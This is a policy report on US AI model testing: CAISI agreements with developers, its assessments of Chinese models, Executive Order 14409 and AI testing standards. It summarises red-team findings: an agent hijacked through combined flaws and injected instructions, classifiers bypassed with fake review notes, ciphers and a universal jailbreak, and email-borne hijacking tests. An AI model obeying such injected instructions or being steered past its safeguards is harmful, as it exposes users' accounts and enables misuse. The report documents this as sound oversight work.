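The 2024 agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Testing before release gives the developer time to fix what the testers find. Testing after release is still useful because attackers invent new methods and developers change their products. In return for access, the institute planned to give each company feedback on making its models safer.

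The 2026 agreements also cover research on AI capabilities and security, and developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to write an attack program scores zero on a test of hacking skill, whether or not it could have written one. Testers therefore need a version without refusals to learn what a criminal could do after getting past them, as well as the version customers use to learn how hard that is.

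CAISI used both kinds of access for a report on a Chinese model in July 2026. It measured the hacking skill of three American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, after switching off their usual screening software. It then tested the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with that software running. An ordinary customer could have done only the second set of tests. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because of its skill at hacking.

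The developer gets free testing by specialists and a point of contact in government, and keeps control of the results. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every leading developer. Secrecy probably makes companies more willing to take part, since a poor result need not reach customers or competitors. But the agreements set no pass mark, so a customer learns very little from hearing that the government has tested a model.

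CAISI has no power to delay a release. If its testers discovered the day before a launch that a stranger could hijack a company's email agent, the company could still launch it. Other parts of the government may have more leverage. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking capabilities. Developers therefore have to consider who else in government might see what they show CAISI.

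The agreements can also change when a new administration takes office. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

### Flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic say they fixed

The best public evidence that this testing makes products safer comes from the companies themselves. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that government testers had found.

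CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI's testers then got around those defences by combining the flaws with a hijacking attack. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on any website where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

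CAISI's team could both do conventional security testing and write hostile messages. Conventional security testers might have found the two flaws and dismissed them, as OpenAI did, and a red team that only wrote hostile messages would have missed them.

Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content such as help with biological weapons. The testers got harmful requests past the classifiers by adding false notes that a person had already reviewed the text, and by disguising the requests with ciphers and substituted characters. They also developed a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many requests. Anthropic said it responded by redesigning part of its safeguards, because a patch for one disguise would have left similar ones working. It also said the testers did better when they had more access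 and could test successive versions.

Both companies chose which cases to describe, and in each case they fixed the flaws. Neither account includes the number of findings the companies rejected or left for later. The companies' own red-teamers might eventually have found the same flaws, although in the ChatGPT Agent case OpenAI's staff had seen them and thought them harmless.

### The assessments of Chinese models

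CAISI publishes much more about Chinese models than about those it tests under agreements. It can download open-weight models without permission, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with its R1 model in January 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the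 same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, that November. By its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI was summarising results as a lag in months, and it concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It calculated this figure in three steps.

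CAISI began by running V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It ran the model on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked the set-up by reproducing one of the company's published scores.

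Next, CAISI combined the scores by item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses the same formula of ability minus difficulty as NIST AI 800-3. CAISI gave each field equal weight and put the abilities on a scale where 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task:

Odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

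Finally, CAISI estimated how far V4 Pro was behind American models. The closest match was GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek had said in its own report that V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old.

The disagreement is largely about which benchmarks to use. Three months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applied many of the same tests to a model from another Chinese company:

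| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 42% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (difficult hacking puzzles) | 32%, estimated from a subset | 39% | 71% |

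The Chinese models are close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics and far behind on the hacking puzzles. On the two software benchmarks, V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 on PortBench, which CAISI built and has kept private. The gap may be wider on PortBench because the Chinese developers trained their models on public tests or very similar material, or because PortBench requires a skill that SWE-bench doesn't. A ceiling on SWE-bench scores doesn't fully explain the smaller gap there, because Mythos Preview reached 90%.

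A single lag in months does not show these differences. A customer who wants help with mathematics could disregard the eight-month lag and choose V4 Pro, which did slightly better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks. CAISI would have reported a different lag if it had tested a different mix of fields.

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with overall abilities like those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and hacking abilities like those of Opus 4.6 from February.

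The report also describes CAISI's private HijackEval, a test similar to the email agent example. The model works in a simulated office and meets hostile instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI started with 31 attacks from public sources. For each combination of model, route and harmful task, it picked the attack that worked best on a set of practice scenarios and then scored it on others. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that writes and refines attacks for a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. As in the hijacking tests of January 2025, a developer who had seen only the results for public attacks would have been too optimistic.

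GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse depended heavily on whether a request sounded malicious. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attacks on a web browser's code without stating a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether, so CAISI's results show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

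### How neutral the assessments are

The Commerce Department presented the first DeepSeek report as a national victory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Nineteen benchmarks can't establish these conclusions about trade and security. Lutnick heads the department that both runs the laboratory and promotes American industry, so his comments also give sceptical readers a reason to look for bias in the tests.

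One of the 2025 measures counted how often models repeated "inaccurate and misleading" narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American models. This measure required someone to judge which narratives to include and what counted as misleading. There was no equivalent headline about American political narratives. Outsiders can't inspect the questions in private benchmarks such as PortBench for mistakes or for tasks that favour one developer's models.

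The conditions of the security tests were also unequal. CAISI tested the American models through their makers' online services, with protective software running, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them without such software. This comparison is fair for a company that plans to run GLM-5.2 on its own computers, but it may be unfair to Z.ai's online service. CAISI warns that tests of that service could give different results.

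Other evidence suggests that CAISI was not trying to make Chinese models look bad. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It credited GLM-5.2 with resisting hijacking attempts. It also used a mathematics prompt written by Z.ai, the model's developer, without which the model's scores would have been 5 to 10% lower. CAISI could easily have left out the favourable findings and the prompt.

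UK AISI tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills with its own tasks and also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow ones. On longer exercises it was closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025. UK AISI estimated the gap with the most advanced closed models at four to seven months, which is consistent with CAISI's result. This is a weaker check than one by a complete outsider because the two institutes work together closely, but UK AISI, unlike CAISI, does not report to Lutnick.

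The measurements therefore seem sound enough to use, especially for hacking. The bias is more likely to come from which models CAISI chooses to study. It writes full reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models, and American models appear in them mainly as baselines. Readers could get a lopsided idea of which products have flaws even if every number is correct.

### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 the administration gave security agencies a central role in testing. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft, which Trump had declined to sign in May, would have asked for 90 days of access. The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*,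 sets out a process with four main steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmarking process for models' hacking capabilities, and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Pentagon as appropriate.
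3. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and power companies on 31 March, the government could have it from 1 March, and the public might not get it until the summer.

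Under the order, the agencies must consult NIST's director when they design the benchmark and the framework for access. Tom's Hardware overstates this supporting role by counting NIST among the agencies building the benchmark. The NIST director is not on the list of officials whom the NSA director consults about individual models. The NSA director could therefore classify a model without asking NIST whether the score was reliable, even though NIST has spent years working out how to write, run and interpret benchmarks.

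The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argues that being labelled a covered frontier model is still compulsory. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes his complaint that the NSA applies the label "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The developer can refuse only to hand over the model. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not know that its model had been close to the threshold, or why.

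Koopman's point is strongest for models already on sale, which the NSA can test as any customer could. The agency can't run a benchmark on an unreleased closed model unless the developer provides access. The label creates no legal duty under the order, but it could still affect a company's reputation or give a future government a list of models to regulate. Some developers might welcome the label, though, because the order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

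The Congressional Research Service worries more about what the process could miss. Leading developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would give hackers an attractive target. The order provides no new money for the work. (Its clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities is a separate arrangement.)

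The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August. The administration finalised the framework that month but refused to release its documents. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether or how a developer can appeal against a mistake, or what happens to a model that does badly.

### Secrecy and the choice of assessor

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A public benchmark for hacking would soon end up in training data and might give attackers useful techniques. If developers knew the exact threshold, they could tune a model to score just below it without making the model less dangerous. NSA staff also have expertise that NIST lacks. They know how foreign governments break into computers and which flaws remain secret, so they can judge whether a model's new technique would help a skilled attacker.

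These arguments justify hiding the questions, and perhaps the threshold, but not the whole method. CAISI keeps PortBench's tasks private but explains what the test measures and how it is scored. An agency could similarly publish its rules for repeated tries, cheating and margins of error without revealing any hacking tasks.

Such rules matter because even good evaluators make mistakes. A classified benchmark could have the same fault as CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which gave agents credit for crashing the target server. A model might then qualify as a covered frontier model because it was good at crashing servers, and nobody outside the agencies could spot the error.

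The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA director's role in both setting the standard and deciding whether a model meets it. The federation, a policy research group, argues that this weakens the framework's credibility because no outside expert is in a position to catch mistakes. It also objects that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although this status brings early access to the most advanced models.

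It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, to carry out the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on AI developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services after an outside assessment. It also proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish the criteria for trusted partners.

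The proposal would make the assessor more independent of the developers than of the government. A laboratory that relies on Pentagon contracts may hesitate to tell the Pentagon that its benchmark is faulty. Still, a second team that reran the tests would probably catch technical errors like the crashed servers, which may be more common than deliberate interference. Adding an assessor would take time, and the order allows only 30 days. The federation thinks the added cost is manageable because the centres already work for the agencies involved.

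Writing the criteria for trusted partners fits NIST's strengths. It would set out requirements that any bank or power company could read, and someone else would decide who met them. This would also give NIST a clearer role than the order does.

### Who directs the centre

NIST's value as an independent voice depends partly on who controls its testing centre, CAISI. The White House seems to have become involved well before the autumn reports that staff were moving there from the centre. According to Reuters, The Information reported in October that Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage the centre jointly about six months earlier. That would have been around April, shortly before CAISI signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House may therefore already have had a part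 in what companies thought were dealings with a measurement laboratory. A White House official cited coordination problems as a reason for moving the three senior staff.

The centre has also lacked a leader who could resist pressure. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, according to an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News. The replacement, Chris Fall, was in post for the May agreements but resigned in July, as *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported. Other staff have also left.

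The centre's limited funding is another weakness. Its budget of $10 million a year amounts to $2 million for each of the five companies with agreements, and it must also pay for assessing Chinese models and writing guidance. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. This suggests that at least one leading developer finds the tests useful, though a company may also prefer a friendly centre without enforcement powers to a regulator.

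Critics fear that political staff could alter findings, but the Associated Press's sources described only informal reporting and no case of anyone changing a result. Informal arrangements make interference hard to detect, however, because they may leave no record of who asked for a change.

### Whether the centre stopped publishing

The most specific allegation of interference is the reported instruction of June 2026 to pause public reports on models. In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The record of publications is more complicated:

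| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | The Wall Street Journal reports the instruction to pause |
| 17 July | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2, completed on 8 July |
| 23 July | CAISI and UK AISI publish a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 |
| August | Members of Congress ask why the reports have stopped |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model |
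| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that the centre has stopped publishing |
| 24 November | The centre opens its draft on measuring uplift for comment |

CAISI (2026) and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) give the dates of the two July assessments. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the September date. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who wrote it, work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

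There was therefore no complete halt. All three model assessments published after June covered Chinese open-weight models, so the instruction may have applied only to American companies' models, or to models that CAISI tests under agreements. This is a guess, because the administration has not published the instruction, but it would explain how officials could order a pause and members of Congress could notice missing reports while assessments of Z.ai's models kept appearing.

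Even this narrower pause was incomplete. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 included American models' scores on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known browser flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41%, Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. CAISI published these scores even though readers could use them to identify an American model as the most dangerous of the four.

Reports on American models had become rare long before June. In late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute and UK AISI published joint results from pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST's list of the US institute's publications includes nothing similar since the institute became CAISI, although it has signed more agreements since then. The June instruction may have formalised an existing practice.

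Whatever the cause, a customer choosing an email agent can find out less about an American model than about GLM-5.2. The customer can read how well GLM-5.2 resisted 31 public attacks and an automated attacker. For an American model, the customer may find a score in a comparison, but the centre and the developer keep any more detailed findings private.

CAISI could publish a dated list of the models it has tested and the areas it examined, leaving out the results to protect companies' confidentiality. Readers would then at least know how many findings were unpublished. Medical researchers register trials before they start for a similar reason, so that others can see which results never appeared. Developers would have to agree to the list, and under the present arrangements the White House might have to as well.

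## How voluntary guidance becomes a standard and then an obligation

NIST's voluntary guidance on testing can gain force if a standards committee turns it into a formal standard and a legislature, government buyer, court or insurer then relies on that standard. NIST is writing its zero draft on AI testing for such a committee.

### From topic to outline

NIST began its zero drafts project in March 2025. People involved in AI standards had told it that they needed standards quickly and that a much wider range of people should help write them. Those needs conflict, because a larger group usually takes longer to agree. NIST decided to collect the wide range of views itself and write as complete a draft as it could, which a standards committee could then use as its starting point.

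After public comment, NIST chose two of its four proposed topics: testing, and the documentation of models and datasets. The other two were terminology for the parts of an AI system, and technical measures against the risks of AI-generated content. For each chosen topic, it publishes an outline, takes comments, writes a draft, revises it through further rounds of comment and submits the result to a standards organisation.

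NIST released its testing outline on 29 July 2025, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025). NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposes a general framework for choosing how to evaluate a system and leaves specific methods to an appendix because they are changing too fast to standardise.

Much of the outline is about vocabulary. It makes "evaluation" the umbrella term for judging, by a documented method, how far a system meets set criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with different goals. Testing is one method of evaluation and must follow a strict, repeatable procedure. Interviewing clerks about the email agent would therefore be evaluation but not testing, which could matter if a contract required "testing". NIST also wants to settle the meaning of "red teaming", a term people in AI use inconsistently.

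The outline then covers how an organisation turns its objectives into something it can assess. NIST warns that an organisation could define "system security" as the security of the model alone and so overlook the infrastructure around it. NIST also notes that there is generally no way to prove mathematically that a large model meets its specification, that results go out of date, and that some disputed questions about ethical behaviour may never be fully testable.

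Comments closed on 12 September 2025. At the end of July 2026 NIST still listed only the outline for this topic, and no draft appears to have followed. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes the draft on the other topic, documentation, as the first that the pilot released.

A finished testing draft would go to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42, a joint AI subcommittee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). INCITS/AI would have to propose it as a new project, and SC 42 would have to accept it. After that, NIST would have no more influence over the text than a typical contributor.

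### The NIST AI Consortium

The testing draft now has its own task group, one of six in the NIST AI Consortium. On 29 May 2026, NIST gave this name to the former AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had brought together more than 280 organisations. Members contribute expertise, data, products or models under a research agreement, so they could supply the draft with examples from real systems. Another task group is preparing templates for documenting datasets, models and test results.

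NIST said in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that it expected work to resume in earnest in August 2026. Foreign organisations can join but individuals cannot. Members may describe the consortium in public only by using a paragraph NIST has written, which includes a statement that NIST does not evaluate or endorse their products. This rule stops vendors from presenting membership as an endorsement, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to learn what each member argued for.

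### What commenters asked NIST to change

Industry groups asked for a more demanding document than NIST had outlined. TechNet (2025), which lobbies for technology companies, wanted red-teaming moved from the appendix and made a core step for high-risk systems. It also requested monitoring after release, a library of standard metrics, a section on agents, and a severity scale modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws.

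*C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025) makes eight requests on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. All eight also appear in TechNet's letter of the same date, and both letters use the unusual phrase "persona-based" red-teaming. NIST should be careful about counting the letters as two independent opinions.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by leading AI developers, wanted separate guidance for the most advanced general-purpose models. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) compares these models with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Testers know what to check in the X-ray program because it has a narrow range of inputs and outputs, but a general-purpose model may have abilities that nobody thought to look for. The forum also asked NIST to distinguish between testing a model and testing a finished product.

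Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million public models, wanted more measurement science. For example, an evaluator might rewrite a multiple-choice question as fill-in-the-blank to see whether the model still answers correctly. The company also asked for rules on detecting contaminated benchmarks and retiring saturated ones, a greater role for affected communities, and help for organisations with small budgets.

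Some of the advice was self-interested. The forum recommended its own technical reports as a source, and Hugging Face suggested trying out the framework on platforms such as its own. Both suggestions may still be good. None of the four organisations asked NIST to set a limit on how often a system may fail, and TechNet praised NIST for not prescribing methods.

### The ISO/IEC testing series and who votes on it

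NIST's draft is meant to fit alongside a series of ISO/IEC documents on AI testing, numbered 42119. One part on general testing is finished, and two that cover red-teaming are not:

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 42119-2 | Applying existing software-testing standards to AI | Published in November 2025 |
| 42119-7 | Red-teaming | Approved project, begun in April 2025 |
| 42119-8 | Assessing systems that generate text from prompts | A working group has prepared a draft |
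| NIST's zero draft | Choosing how to evaluate an AI system | Outline, not yet submitted |

Under Part 2, as ISO (2025) summarises it, testers begin with a system's risks and choose techniques to suit them. An organisation would use NIST's framework before that, to help decide whether testing is the right way to answer its question.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, which covers red-teaming, will set out terminology, how to choose objectives and ways to attack a system, and how to plan and run an exercise. Singapore proposed Part 8, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* describes that document as building on Part 7, so a delay to Part 7 could also delay Part 8.

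Individual experts draft the documents, and each participating national body has one vote on them. A technical specification, the type of document in this series, needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so if 30 countries voted, 11 could block it. Singapore's vote counts as much as that of the United States, where INCITS/AI brings together companies, agencies and others to settle the national position. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) calls government agencies "one set of stakeholders among many" in the American system.

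ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) went through its final ballot between June and August 2025. According to the draft's cover, such texts can become "standards to which reference may be made in national regulations".

### Four routes to binding force

Citation in law is the most direct route. The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and relies on harmonised standards for the technical detail. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply, but only once the Commission has cited the standards in the Official Journal. A company can ignore a standard, but it must then show compliance another way, which may be harder and more expensive.

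These standards are very late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Legislators cited the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and the rest are still in development. Publication alone does not create the presumption of conformity, so a company should check that a standard is listed in the Official Journal before relying on it.

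The European Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October. It recommends its Code of Practice instead, but signing the code does not bring the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

In Europe, the wait for voluntary documents has delayed a binding law. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the postponement only gave the EU more time and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems largely in place.

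American states have used a looser kind of reference. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives companies a defence if they discover their own violation through certain means, such as red-teaming or an internal review. A review counts only if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, the companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework. A company can disregard NIST's advice without breaking the law, but it may lose a defence it later needs. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as first passed, also rewarded companies for following NIST's framework, but legislators postponed the law before it took effect.

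Governments can also impose requirements as customers. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying. According to NIST, CAISI will support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a GSA platform that gives agencies access to AI models. The agreement puts no duty on vendors, but if GSA made an evaluation a condition of selling through the platform, a vendor that refused would lose those sales. A test result written into a contract would bind the vendor under ordinary contract law.

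The fourth route is through courts and insurers. In an American negligence case, a court can treat a recognised standard as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. If the email agent leaked a client's payroll file, the client's lawyer could ask why the vendor had skipped the red-teaming described in an ISO document. But following the usual practice is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply radios either.

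Insurers can charge more or refuse cover before anyone is harmed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has written a standard for AI agents that draws on NIST's risk framework, and links insurance to audits against that standard. A vendor could then end up following parts of NIST's advice because a customer insists on insurance.

### Who decides how much error is too much

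Suppose a company wants to buy a program that screens job applicants. SC 42's project 4213 covers performance metrics for this kind of sorting. A standard of this type can define the rate of wrongful rejection as the share of qualified applicants in the test that the program rejects. If it rejects 34 of 400 qualified applicants, the rate is 8.5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points.

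The standard sets no pass mark, and the AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy for high-risk systems. The company might write a limit of 10% into the contract. The contract would also have to specify how to treat uncertainty, because the estimate is below 10% but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11.2%. If the contract required the whole interval to be below the limit, the program would fail. If a test of 1,600 qualified applicants found the same rate, the margin of error would narrow to about 1.4 points and the program would just pass.

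This division of labour is sensible, since engineers know how to estimate an error rate but have no special authority to decide how many qualified people may lose a chance of a job. Still, the committee can influence a decision about fairness just by choosing a metric. Suppose that half of the 400 applicants were women, and the program wrongly rejected 24 of the women (12%) but only 10 of the men (5%). If the standard required vendors to report only the overall rate, buyers would not see this difference and could not set a limit on it.

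### Industry influence and open comment

Critics argue that large companies dominate the committees that write AI standards. Little public information exists on who sits on them, which is itself a concern. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 27 November 2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission on how the organisations writing these standards work.

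Large companies have clear advantages even without improper influence. They can pay specialists to attend meetings for years. A multinational can also place staff on several countries' committees, which weakens the safeguard of one vote per country. ISO also charges for the finished standards, including 159 Swiss francs for the 34 pages of Part 2.

Defenders of the system reply that anyone can comment. NIST accepts comments by email and puts them on the public record, and BSI's *PD ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025 Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) includes a comment form. They can also point out that many of the people who know how to test advanced models work for the companies that build them, so a committee that excluded industry might write a standard that nobody could follow. The Frontier Model Forum adds that testing for biological risks requires people with laboratory experience.

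Companies' expertise is a good reason to include them, but not to let them outnumber everyone else. Open comment is a weaker reply, because commenters have no vote and drafters can ignore them. NIST's outline for the zero draft and the letters about it are public, so once there is a draft, anyone can at least check whose requests NIST accepted. Outsiders can rarely do this with an ISO committee, which shares most of its working papers only with its members.

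### Whether standards can keep up

NIST lists "trailing the technology" among the ways AI standards differ from many others. The red-teaming part of the ISO/IEC series has been under way since April 2025, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. In the summer of 2026, Z.ai released two successive models within two months. A committee writing tests for one generation of models would probably finish after most customers had switched to newer ones.

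The usual reply is that a standard should contain only what changes slowly. Definitions, the steps for planning an evaluation and the contents of a report can outlast many models. NIST can put faster-changing advice in its own guidance, such as AI 800-2 and the TEVV-Athlon, which it can revise without an international vote. But a standard general enough to last may give testers very little guidance. TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce made this complaint when they objected to red-teaming's placement in an appendix.

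Zero drafts were supposed to save time, but they have not yet done so for testing, and sixteen months after the outline SC 42 has nothing to vote on. NIST has also changed how it describes the field. It first called testing methods too unsettled for detailed rules, then eight months later, in March 2026, listed testing methods and metrics among the topics that were "urgently needed" and ready for standardisation. Both descriptions can be right for different systems. In the outline, NIST calls the methods for supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, relatively mature. A committee could therefore standardise error rates for the applicant-screening program now and wait to do the same for agents.

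### Value judgements in technical language

The third objection is the hardest to answer, because a choice that looks technical can decide how much risk the public bears. One such choice is the baseline for measuring a model's risk, which a committee could settle in one sentence of a testing standard. The Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to include "marginal risk", which is close to uplift but can also compare a model with its rivals. Suppose 30% of amateurs could complete a dangerous task with an ordinary search engine, 48% with AI models already on sale and 50% with a new one. The new model's marginal risk is 20 percentage points compared with the search engine, but only 2 compared with its rivals. If every developer used its rivals as the baseline, each could truthfully report adding very little risk while the success rate kept climbing.

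NIST leaves each organisation to set its own objectives, with input from the people affected. This keeps NIST out of many political arguments, but it lets a vendor choose the baseline that suits it. As with attack success rates, it would be better for standards to require results under more than one reasonable choice, such as both baselines for marginal risk, or error rates for men and women as well as the average. Legislators and buyers would then have the figures they need to set a limit.

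Governments also put their values into these documents. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. It also called for using American influence in standards bodies to promote approaches that "reflect American values". Elected governments are entitled to such preferences, but they can have wider effects than voters realise when other laws refer to the documents. Texas law, for example, refers to the latest version of the Generative AI Profile, so a similar edit to that document would change what a company must do to use the Texas defence, without a vote in the Texas legislature.

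## How other countries divide the work

NIST runs America's measurement laboratory, tests advanced models through CAISI and drafts text for standards committees. Most other governments split these jobs among several bodies, some of which have much closer ties than NIST does to the authorities that can penalize companies.

| Country | Measurement laboratory | Formal standards | Tests of advanced models | Enforcement |
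|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | NPL | BSI | UK AISI | Existing regulators, such as the data protection authority |
| France | LNE | AFNOR | INESIA, a partnership that includes LNE | The European Commission for general-purpose models, French authorities for most other products |
| Singapore | National Metrology Centre | Enterprise Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute, with IMDA | Existing regulators, including a data protection commission within IMDA |
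| Japan | National Metrology Institute of Japan | Japanese Industrial Standards Committee | Japan AI Safety Institute, mainly through guides and tools | Ministries, under existing laws |
| China | National Institute of Metrology | Standardization Administration of China, through national committees | State laboratories and technical centres | Cyberspace Administration of China |

### A British finding that the regulator missed

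Some of NPL's work on AI is close to its traditional business. It has developed a way to quantify the uncertainty of an industrial temperature sensor that checks itself, and has applied its methods to wearable devices that doctors can use to screen patients for an irregular heartbeat.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has tested facial recognition software that British police use to find suspects. The software compares a picture, such as a security camera image, with more than 19 million custody photographs, and police run about 25,000 searches a month. In December 2025 NPL published its results for the algorithm, which is made by Cognitec. One measure was the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people who aren't in the database that still return a match.

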